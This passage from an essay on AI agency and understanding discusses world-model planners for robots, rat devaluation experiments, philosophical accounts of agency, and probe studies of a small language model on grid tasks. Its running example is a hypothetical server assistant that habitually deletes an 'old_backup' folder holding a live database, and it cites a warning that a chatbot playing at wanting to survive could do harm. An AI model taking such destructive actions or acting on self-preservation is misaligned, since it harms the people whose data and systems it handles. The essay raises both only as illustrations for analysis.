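The planner did at least as well on every task, and much better on most of those that involved an object. The individual figures are rough, though. The planner succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing the box requires grasping it first.

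The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings and the planner on about 23,000, but the planner was also trained on the million hours of internet video. The planner's better results might come partly from what it learned about objects from that video. Octo is also an older model, and the result doesn't show how the planner would compare with π0.5.

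Planning did not remove the need for a suitable camera position either. V-JEPA 2 has to work out from the picture which way the arm will move, often without the robot's base in view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well throughout. Copying robots that fail when the camera moves have much the same weakness.

Planning is also slow. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, so a task of 18 actions needed almost five minutes of planning. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another project involving LeCun, reduced this to less than a second for a complete plan, using a far smaller model that trains on one graphics card in a few hours. In simulation, it beat two earlier planners at pushing a block into position and at moving a jointed arm. It did worse than both at the simplest task, moving between two rooms, perhaps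 because its training method suits more varied scenes. It still plans only a short way ahead.

Copying can make planning more efficient by suggesting which actions to consider. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to produce actions from demonstrations and to predict the results of those actions. The model can act directly, or it can propose several actions and evaluate them with its predictions. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier planners of the same family, and 46.2% on tasks with distant goals, up from 10.9%. MuZero similarly uses its policy to choose which moves to examine more closely.

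### Predicting where the demonstrator was going

*Predictive inverse dynamics models* first predict what the scene will look like next if the demonstration continues, then infer which action would produce that scene. The second step is called *inverse dynamics* because it works backwards from a change in the scene to the action that would cause it.

Zhu notes that a policy, a prediction of an action's result and inverse dynamics can all come from the same joint probabilities of actions and outcomes. Suppose that in 100 recorded moments, the demonstrator closed the gripper and lifted a cup 60 times, closed it and lost the cup 10 times, and left the cup in place by keeping the gripper open 30 times.

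- The policy gives the probability that the demonstrator closes the gripper, which is 70/100 = 70%.
- The outcome prediction gives the probability that the cup rises if the demonstrator closes the gripper, which is 60/70, or about 86%.
- Inverse dynamics gives the probability that the demonstrator closed the gripper if the cup rose, which is 60/60 = 100%.

As in the boxes example, the 86% may be too high for a robot that closes its gripper where the demonstrator would not have closed it.

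Inverse dynamics helps when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators walk round an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The current position alone leaves the next action uncertain, but the action is clear once the next position is known. However, the model has to predict that next position, and a bad prediction will lead to the wrong action.

Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* reports tests in a simple two-dimensional world and a video game, but not on robots. In the simple world, behaviour cloning needed two to five times as many demonstrations as the predictive model to do equally well. In the game, the predictive model succeeded 85% of the time after 15 demonstrations, while cloning levelled off at about 60%. Cloning can do better when the predictions are so unreliable that they mislead the system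 more than they clarify the next action.

Such a system predicts outcomes and uses the predictions, but it does not plan. It predicts where a demonstrator would go next and works out how to get there, without comparing the results of that move with the results of alternatives. If every demonstrator took a route that damages the floor, a system that predicted the route correctly would take it too.

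### Predicting video and actions together

*World action models* predict future video frames and the robot's actions together. Engineers usually start with a video generator, already trained on videos of scenes changing over time, and train it further on robot recordings. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), predicts a short stretch of video and actions, and the robot carries out the actions. The program then feeds the real camera images back into the model so errors in the predicted frames don't build up.

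Generating video takes a lot of computing time. Fast-WAM skips it after training and still does about as well on familiar tasks. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) checked whether this also holds on unfamiliar tasks. They trained two versions of the same model, only one of which let the part that chooses actions use the part that predicts future frames while the robot was acting.

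| Success rate in simulation | With future frames | Without future frames |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed tasks from *LIBERO-Plus* | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Familiar tasks after 10 demonstrations each | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after watching videos of them | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The two versions perform almost equally well on familiar tasks but very differently in the last row. The videos for that test showed a robot doing the new tasks but did not include its motor commands. The first version could turn what it had watched into actions, but the second hardly could.

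Surprisingly, the model did not have to finish predicting the video. This kind of generator starts with random noise in place of the future frames and removes it over several passes until a clear picture appears. The researchers stopped it after the first of ten passes, when the frames were still pure noise, and had the robot act on the network's internal activity at that point. On one group of tasks, this beat the version without future frames by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test. Running the other nine passes never added more than 1.8 points.

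The first pass may help because the network's activity already contains a rough forecast, which the later passes turn into a picture. This seems more likely than the pass simply giving the network more room to compute, because extra computation would not easily explain the last row of the table, where the useful information came from watching videos of the new tasks. The result therefore weakens Fast-WAM's suggestion that prediction matters only in training. It does not show that the robot has to compare several futures, since these models predict only one.

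*OpenWAM* (2026) finds no substantial overall gap between world action models and vision-language-action models. World action models fit familiar conditions better, while vision-language-action models generalise better to unfamiliar ones, and enough varied training data can make up for either weakness. π0.5, a vision-language-action model, fits this pattern. It scores 85.7% on *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 79.5% for Simple-WAM, an improved model that Zhou, Ni and colleagues built around the first pass, although π0.5 had also learned from other robot data.

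Success rates may hide differences in how the robots behave. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that world action models often made more progress with the object they were supposed to move and disturbed other objects less. However, the models it compared differ in many ways, so predicting the future may not have caused the difference. All the tests were also in simulation.

### When a predicted video only looks right

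A predicted video of a robot lifting a cup can look convincing even if the motor commands would have made the gripper miss. Like an assistant's deletion of "old_backup", the prediction would be plausible because it matches what usually happens next. LeCun argues in his slides that world models should not be video generators. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether realistic video generators reliably capture physical laws, and so whether they can help with planning.

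Planning with a video generator tests its predictions, because the robot fails if the predicted results of its actions are wrong. Assran and colleagues did this with Cosmos, a generator trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained it further on the robot recordings so that it took actions into account, then used it in place of V-JEPA 2's predictor. In one of the laboratories, the robot reached a position in 80% of attempts and grasped a box in 20%, but it never grasped a cup or completed a pick-and-place task. With V-JEPA 2, the robot in the same laboratory completed pick-and-place tasks in 80% of attempts with a cup and 50% with a box.

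This doesn't prove that the generated videos were wrong. Cosmos may have predicted most outcomes well enough but missed good actions because the researchers limited it to 80 candidates per round instead of 800. Even with that limit, it needed four minutes to choose each action. The researchers had also built the competing system, although they did adjust Cosmos's training to improve its results.

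A more direct test keeps the scene fixed and changes only the action. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2 a picture of the arm and a goal picture with the arm 10 centimetres to one side, then had it score many different movements. The movement with the best score was in the right direction but only about half as long as needed. The model had therefore learned which way a command moves the arm, but not accurately how far. A robot that takes a new picture after each action can cover the remaining distance with its next movements, but it can't correct an error this way if the first movement knocks over a glass.

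Researchers can also test whether a model detects impossible events. Maes and colleagues tested *LeWorldModel* on sequences in which an object suddenly either jumped to another place or changed colour. They measured surprise as the difference between what the model predicted and what happened next. Surprise rose sharply when objects jumped, in all three simulated environments, but the smaller rise for colour changes was not statistically significant. The model had apparently learned that objects don't jump, and an object's position matters more than its colour for the task of moving it.

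But a jumping object is an obvious violation, and a model can detect it without predicting accurately how a block will turn when the robot pushes one corner. When the researchers converted the model's predictions for a robot arm back into pictures, the overall layout was right, but finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, were sometimes wrong. If a grasp depends on that angle, the model may give a good score to a movement that fails.

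## When a system counts as an agent

Premise 3 claims that a real agent must choose its actions by predicting their outcomes. By that standard, a robot that plans with V-JEPA 2 could be an agent, but a robot that runs π0.5 could not. Yet people are the clearest example of agents, and they do many things without comparing outcomes. Someone who sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday may head towards the office out of habit. Psychologists have a test that distinguishes such habits from actions that a person or animal takes to get a result.

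### Rats and unwanted food

Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends both on what the animal expects it to cause and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. A habit is a response to a cue that was present when the response was rewarded, regardless of how much the animal wants the outcome now. An observer watching a rat press a lever for food can't tell whether the action is goal-directed or a habit.

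In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished goal-directed action from habit with a method now known as *outcome devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. Then, without letting the rats press, they put them off the food by pairing it with a drug that made them ill. Finally, they returned the lever, supplied no food, and counted the presses. In a comparison group, they paired the drug with a different food, which the rats had received without pressing. The rats that had been put off the lever's food pressed less than the comparison group.

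The experimenters must withhold the food at the end because otherwise a rat could learn by trial and error that pressing the lever now had a nasty result, much as the delivery robot with stored values learned that room A was empty. A rat that presses less without getting any new food must be combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that the food is no longer good.

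Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. They could drink that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned by pressing than after drinking the other one.

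Long training can remove the effect. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found, and many later studies confirmed, that overtrained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

The pattern is less regular than textbooks suggest, though. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol after drinking their fill, although individual rats varied. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats adjusted their pressing after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, so insensitivity is not always the result of long practice. In five experiments, de Wit and colleagues failed to create habits in people by training them for longer.

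A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't learned that the food is worth less. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were less hungry. The drop in hunger made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. A rat that has only eaten pellets when hungry may have no way of knowing that they are less attractive when it is less hungry.

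Passing the test does not show that a rat searches through possible futures either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early experiments changed only the value of the outcome. An animal that had stored how often each action leads to each outcome could pass by looking up the new value. The delivery robot could do the same if it stored the chance of reaching each room after each turn.

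Changing the route would distinguish that robot from one that searches. Suppose builders alter the left corridor so that it leads to room C, and the robot detects this when someone sets it down halfway along. It is then returned to the lobby with a parcel for C. If it simulates the trip step by step, it goes left. If it relies on its stored chances, it still turns right, because it has not yet made the trip from the lobby and updated them.

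### Devaluing an outcome for a machine

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes the same experiment for AI agents, to help explain why some patients repeat actions despite unwanted consequences. The experimenter starts with an agent that has learned from the consequences of its actions, then devalues the outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

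For the assistant on the full server, the test could go as follows:

1. A developer trains it on many servers where deleting old folders frees space and compressing logs makes backups faster, and rewards both results equally.
2. The company installs a much larger disk, so that free space is no longer worth anything. The developer tells the assistant this without mentioning deletion.
3. The developer offers it a direct choice between more free space and faster backups, to check that it has taken in the change.
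4. It then chooses between deleting and compressing, with training switched off and no results shown.
5. The developer repeats the test on copies that have had more or less training.

If the assistant switches to compressing straight away, its deletions depended on the value of free space. If it keeps deleting even though step 3 showed that it no longer preferred free space, deletion has become something like a habit.

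Setting the reward to zero without telling the assistant works as a test only if the assistant can learn about the change some other way. A network that no longer learns, and whose input contains nothing about the change, has to carry on as before, just like a rat that has never tasted the pellets on a full stomach. If the assistant is told about the change in words, it might stop because its training text is full of people who stop doing things once there is no point, and that is how such a story usually continues.

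*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* therefore concludes that the agent's behaviour does very little to narrow down the explanation, and bases the experiment on interventions. For example, a researcher might edit the assistant's internal encoding of what deletion achieves, leave its encoding of the value of free space unchanged, and see whether it stops deleting.

### Agents that model their options

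Some philosophers make prediction essential to agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. On this account, which covers living and artificial systems, that ability explains the other typical features of agents. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) also includes a world model among its criteria, along with action based on beliefs and desires, and action whose causes can be traced.

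A clone that has learned only which action goes with which situation fails Davoody Beni's condition, and so does a reinforcement learner that stores a single total for each action. MuZero meets it, at least for the consequences that affect winning. Language models probably meet it for the commands and programs whose results they can predict. However, an ordinary world model is enough if "counterfactual" means only that an agent must predict what each available action would lead to, but not if it means that the agent must work out what would have happened had it acted differently on the same occasion, as with the drifting boat.

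The condition concerns an ability, so an agent doesn't have to use it every time. A commuter who drives to the office out of habit can still imagine where another road leads. Premise 3 is stronger because it concerns how an agent actually chooses.

### Agents that learned from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, proposes a less demanding standard for agency. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent is a system that has learned to respond selectively to features of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets that standard, but so does AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, and nobody would naturally call it an agent.

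According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. Its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, and its training only compares each label with the correct one. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the score, is sensitive to instrumental value. Suppose picking up a key earns no points but lets the player open a door worth 100. After enough games, reinforcement learning passes credit for the 100 points back to the key, so DQN learns to pick up the key because doing so leads to those points.

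This doesn't require DQN to represent the door as a result of taking the key. The simplest method Butlin discusses just records the total score that followed each action and averages it over many games. Through those totals, an action's effects shape what the system learns, and he thinks that is enough for minimal agency.

In his view, a clone that pressed the same buttons as DQN in every possible situation would still not be an agent, because it learned only to match DQN's moves. He counts DQN itself as an agent even after its developers switch off learning, because its moves still result from the right kind of history.

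That verdict is strange, but Butlin reaches it because he thinks a system's history determines what counts as success for it. If DQN makes a bad move and the clone copies it, DQN has failed, because it learned to score points, but the clone has succeeded, because it learned to match DQN. He accepts that an exact replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first, because it would have no history.

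Language models trained only to predict text are not agents by Butlin's conditions. During training, the next word comes from the recorded text whatever the model predicted, so the model can't learn to write one word for the sake of a later one. Current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, and when the training tasks have many steps, the models' earlier actions affect what they see later. By Butlin's conditions, that training would make them agents to the extent that it shapes what they do.

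He doesn't think planning is enough either. A program that searches with a model supplied by its programmer has learned nothing, so he doesn't count classical planners such as LAMA as agents, even though they choose actions by predicting the outcomes. On his account, choosing by prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for minimal agency.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that use a model to search forward through possible actions and their outcomes can have a further kind of agency, because they can act for reasons. If the assistant deletes last year's logs because it predicts that this will free space without harming the database, it acts on a fact that counts in favour of deleting them. A reinforcement learner with only stored values may delete the same logs because similar deletions have earned rewards, without representing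 any such fact.

### When an action starts to do something else

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This test does not rely on knowing a system's history.

Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

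0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The mouse has a 30% chance of succeeding if it goes left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four, going left succeeds 70% of the time and going right 30%. A mouse that knows about the ice, or has had enough trials to learn about it, will then go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will stop the water, but it won't change if someone widens the pipe.

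Devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth. Kenton and colleagues also change whether the action produces the outcome, and they allow time for learning. An overtrained rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants would probably stop if the lever kept delivering that food, so it can fail the devaluation test but pass theirs. The delivery robot with stored values would also pass, once it had learned from its wasted trips.

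Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, which can no longer change. Butlin counts that fixed policy as an agent because of how it came about.

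Even the process that trains an imitator may not count as an agent. If the effect of an action changes but the recordings of the demonstrators stay the same, training produces the same imitator. The demonstrators would have to notice the change and make new recordings, so the adaptation comes from them.

A language model is harder to classify, because it can change what it does within a conversation while its network stays fixed. A tester could tell the model that on a particular server the "delete" command moves a folder to an archive and the "archive" command erases it. If the model switches commands to suit its task, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. Some models kept adding after a rule had swapped plus and minus, which suggests that they may fail to adapt when a word has a strong familiar meaning. GPT-6 Astra's success at games that come without instructions suggests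 that current models can adapt, at least in simple settings. The clearest test would be to swap two controls in a game that Astra had mastered.

### Degrees of agency

So far each definition gives a yes or a no. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks no single condition can do all the work people want from the word, and rates systems on five dimensions instead:

- **Goal-directedness.** At the low end, attributing goals to the system helps to predict it. At the high end, the system chooses by combining what its actions lead to with how much it values those results.
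- **Autonomy.** The system starts acting without a prompt, and relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy.** It changes the world without a person carrying out its suggestions.
- **Planning.** It acts for the sake of later steps, over longer or shorter periods.
- **Intentionality.** It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons.

According to Dung, a reinforcement learner has at least a minimal capacity for planning, because it learns to take actions that are rewarded only later. A language model that just answers questions has a minimal goal, which is to predict text accurately. But it lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and it lacks efficacy because it only produces text. A version that runs commands on a server has more efficacy. A robot arm trained purely by imitation might have high efficacy but little capacity for planning.

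Dung has a stricter standard than Butlin for acting for a reason. He thinks that choosing actions by their predicted outcomes is only a high level of goal-directedness. To act for a reason, a system may also have to recognise it as a reason and be able to approve or reject it. Otherwise, the brain's unconscious calculations for moving a hand could count as acting for reasons.

Some philosophers deny that better prediction would make a language model an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply three conditions from theories that tie the mind to a living body. An agent must be the product of its own activity, as an organism is when it maintains its body; it must generate its own norms or goals; and it must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and they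 call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

These objections seem to apply equally to MuZero, which doesn't maintain itself and gets its goal from the rules for winning. A system could predict consequences perfectly and still fail all three conditions, while bacteria are good candidates for meeting them even though they predict very little. A bacterium has something at stake because it dies if it goes the wrong way. But knowing whether the assistant has anything at stake doesn't help much in predicting whether it will notice the link to "old_backup".

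### Characters played by a model

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, gave a different reason for doubt in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. If it writes that it wants to protect the customers' data, that wish belongs to the character, much as the desire for revenge belongs to Hamlet rather than the actor playing him.

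The game of twenty questions illustrates the point. A person who says they have thought of an object has usually picked one. A language model may not have, and may just be giving answers that fit many objects. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Until the model names an object, there may be no fact about which one it "had in mind".

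On this view, a language model is more like an imitator than it appears, even when its character plans ahead and explains its reasons. But the distinction between actor and character matters less when the model can run commands, because a model that plays a careless administrator can delete a real database. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that a chatbot that only plays at wanting to survive could still do great harm.

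Role play also affects what a devaluation test would measure. If a prompt can replace a cautious administrator with a reckless one, the model may value an outcome only while it plays a particular character. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. A model whose aims change with every rewording of the prompt would do badly by that standard, even if each of its characters predicted outcomes well.

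### Measuring how far a model pursues a goal

A system that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability or may not be trying hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best it could have achieved by fully using the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

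In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is imprecise. Suppose that random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, that the model's measuring ability would let it reach 18, and that it actually reaches 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. The researchers tested the parts of the task separately to find out what the model is capable of, for example by asking it only to estimate a block's height.

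None of the eight models, all now old, was clearly fully goal-directed on every task. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task, although most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was all they had to do. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only a little.

This score does not measure what the psychologists measure, since a well-trained habit that always got the best possible result would score 1. Everitt and colleagues note that one of their alternative measures, the number of measurements a model takes, can be high because the model is stuck in a loop.

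Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid. It saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and in layout from no walls to mazes with only one route. For each combination of size and wall density, the model made ten attempts on each of ten grids.

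The model's moves got worse as the grids got larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its poor moves were towards the key. On a third type of grid, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key.

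A useless key is a little like food that a rat no longer wants. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in its instructions. But they didn't train the model to fetch keys for a reward and then remove the reward, so they can't say how strong the association was to begin with, or whether the model had registered that the key was useless. Picking up a key on an equally short route also does no harm by itself.

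The researchers trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. On 11 × 11 grids, the probe was right for 75.7% of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but located walls poorly. The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps and compared them with the moves the model made.

| Grids | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Poor moves that were best on the decoded map |
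|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Mazes with one route | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column matters most for agency. A model that heads the wrong way because it is mistaken about where the goal is is still pursuing the goal, just as a robot that reaches for a bottle after it has moved may still be trying to grasp it. On average, 57.9% of the model's poor moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of these moves must match the map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and on open ground two of them are often equally good.

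A second probe was used to test for plans in the model's activity. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe correctly predicted its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe correctly predicted all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contained some information about its next several moves.

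It isn't clear that the model used this information. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choice changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. Even being able to read a plan from the model's activity does not show that the model compared several routes, so the evidence does not establish goal-directed action in the psychologists' sense.

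### Acting from habit

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing the lever out of habit is still an agent, since it can still act for a goal elsewhere in its cage. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers have had trouble explaining elementary forms of agency because they start from deliberate human action. Premise 3 has the same fault if it is meant to cover every act of every agent.

A more defensible version would require that an agent can choose by predicting outcomes and sometimes does. Davoody Beni's definition requires only the ability, and Butlin's minimal agents don't need even that. Whichever definition of "agent" is right, a system that acts *in order to* bring about a result, and would stop as soon as that result was no longer its goal, needs some representation of what its action leads to. Stored probabilities of reaching each outcome can sometimes provide this representation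 without a search.

As a claim about reliability, premise 3 must also allow for habits, which work well as long as nothing important changes. *Predictive representations* describes a theory in which the brain can act from habit or by looking ahead, and for each action relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate. A sensible assistant might likewise clear temporary files out of habit but look ahead before touching anything unfamiliar.

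An assistant can be most confident in a habit when that habit is about to fail. After thousands of harmless deletions, an assistant that looked ahead only when it was unsure would have no doubt about deleting a folder called "old_backup", and so would not consider the consequences.

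## Understanding a consequence and acting on it

An assistant that deletes "old_backup" out of habit might have correctly predicted the effect of the deletion if asked beforehand. According to premise 2, a system that understands the consequences of an action must be able to predict them. The premise leaves open whether correct predictions are enough for understanding, and whether the system must also act on them.

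### Answering what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Many philosophers think of understanding in a similar way. For example, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that Stephen Grimm describes understanding as seeing how the parts of something fit together. Someone who sees this can cope with new circumstances and predict what a change would do.

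Suppose a colleague tells the assistant that deleting "old_backup" would destroy the company's data. The assistant can now predict the outcome correctly by repeating the warning. But the outcome depends at least on whether the folder holds the live database and whether a copy exists elsewhere. If the folder holds the database and there is no copy, deleting it destroys the data. If there is a copy, the database fails until somebody restores it. If the database is elsewhere, the deletion only frees space.

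An assistant that repeats the warning is right about the server today, but it will be wrong as soon as someone makes a copy or moves the database. An assistant that knows how the outcome depends on both facts can answer for every combination of them and work out that moving the database first would make the deletion safe.

On this account, premise 2 is true but requires little, because a single correct prediction can come from hearsay. Understanding a consequence requires correctly answering a range of what-if questions, and a system understands it better the more of them it can answer. Language models can already answer many such questions about commands and programs, though less reliably when a familiar name suggests the wrong answer.

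### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that correct answers are never enough to show understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding either the questions or the answers. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

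Block's conversation machine looked up stored replies, so one could object that it used the wrong kind of program. Searle's argument is meant to cover every program. His rulebook could contain a detailed model of the server and instructions for working out the result of any command. If someone asked in Chinese what deleting "old_backup" would do, Searle would produce the right answer by following the rules, without knowing that the question was about a folder.

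Some critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. This is not decisive, because it assumes that Searle would have to share any understanding that arose from the rules he was carrying out. Other critics would connect the room to cameras and mechanical arms. Searle thought the signals from a camera would just give him more symbols to handle.

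Premise 2 can be true even if Searle is right, because it makes prediction necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Searle denies that anyone could establish understanding by testing predictions. His objection doesn't bear on the safety of the database, though, because he assumes that the room answers as well as a person who understands the question.

### A divided field

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey from that year in which 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Those who credited models with understanding pointed to the models' high scores on tests of reading and reasoning. Their opponents replied that the models had learned the form of language without any experience of what it describes;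 a model can use the word "tickle", for instance, without ever having felt a tickle.

High scores can also come from clues that have nothing to do with the subject. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on a test of choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the correct answer. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

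Mitchell and Krakauer contrast such clues with the compact causal models that people use to predict events, imagine alternatives and plan experiments. They thought language models had shown only slight signs of these abilities, but they were writing about GPT-3 and its contemporaries. They also asked whether a system's statistical correlations would still count as "shortcuts" if they let it do everything that human understanding does. For the consequences of actions, the answer should depend on whether the predictions stay correct when somebody changes the situation, a test that BERT's clue failed. Unless one agrees with Searle, it would be hard to say what an assistant's correlations lacked if they gave the right answer after every relevant change to the server.

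*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer never define "understanding". It proposes a framework of questions, answers and explanations that researchers can adapt to the kind of understanding they want to study. For premise 2, the questions would be about the consequences of actions.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on tasks in which familiar word patterns often lead to the wrong answer. They described invented languages with very unusual rules, gave no examples, and had each model write 50 answers per rule. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that superficial word statistics cannot explain this, though they don't claim that the models understand as people do. They also suggest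 that models may be limited less by a lack of knowledge than by poor control over which patterns determine their output. If so, a model could know a rule and still write the words that usually come next.

### Good mechanisms and bad ones in the same network

Beckmann and Queloz offer an explanation of how that could happen. They judge understanding by the mechanisms inside a network, and distinguish three grades of it:

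- **Conceptual understanding.** The network uses one internal encoding for many descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found an encoding in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The network encodes facts that connect these things, and may update them as the situation changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
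- **Principled understanding.** The network replaces many memorised facts with a procedure that generates them.

Their best example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 55 + 71, which is 126, the answer is 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle on which 113 steps make a full turn. A rotation of 55 steps followed by one of 71 ends 13 steps past the starting point. A single circle doesn't separate neighbouring answers very clearly, so the network combined the results from five circles turning at different speeds.

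On the full server, conceptual understanding would let the assistant recognise a link under any of its names. State-of-the-world understanding would let it represent that the database's link leads to "old_backup". With principled understanding, it would also know that anything that reaches its files through a link will fail if someone deletes the folder the link leads to. Only this principle would help on a new server where nobody had given a warning.

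The three grades can exist alongside much cruder methods, in what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the answer is about 92 while others compute that it ends in 5, and the combined result is 95. Researchers have also found mechanisms that conflict. One correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but others respond to whether the argument's content is believable and can outweigh it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if the conclusion is unbelievable, such as "some apples are institutions".

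A yes or no answer to whether such a model understands logic would be misleading, because part of the network gets the argument right but the model's answer is still wrong. Similarly, the taxi network had an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes lost track of its position. A system might also correctly predict what an action would do and then take that action anyway.

### Moving into a wall

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, the small open model that Arghal and colleagues had tested on similar grids. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. Before each move, the researchers gave it the whole grid as text and told it whether it was carrying the key. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

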